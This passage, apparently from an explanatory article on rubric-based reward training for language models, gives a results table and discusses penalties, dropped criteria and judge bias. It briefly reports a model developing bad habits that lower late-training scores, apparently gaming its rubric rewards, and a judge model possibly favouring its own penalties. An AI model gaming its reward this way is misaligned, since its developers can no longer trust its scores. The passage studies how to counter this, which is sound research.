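| Medical questions | Dropping about half the criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science questions | Dropping about half the criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Penalties kept the late scores above the best the model reached without them, while dropping criteria only slowed the decline. GLM 5.2 also judged the counselling replies, so its scores could have been biased towards its own penalties, but a second judge, Kimi K3, found a similar gain. Penalties can't prevent a bad habit from starting, because the model has to show it before anyone can describe it.

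The evidence for rewarding variety is indirect. Dropping criteria kept the model's answers more varied late in training, but Yang and colleagues didn't reward variety itself. A developer could give extra points to stories that differ from others written for the same prompt, but that reward would need a minimum standard of quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* raised the temperature to make Zephyr's stories less predictable, and one story described a river on a map, said that the river hadn't existed for centuries, and then asked how it could be missing from the map. The researchers rated the ordinary story better and more creative in all four pairs they read blind.
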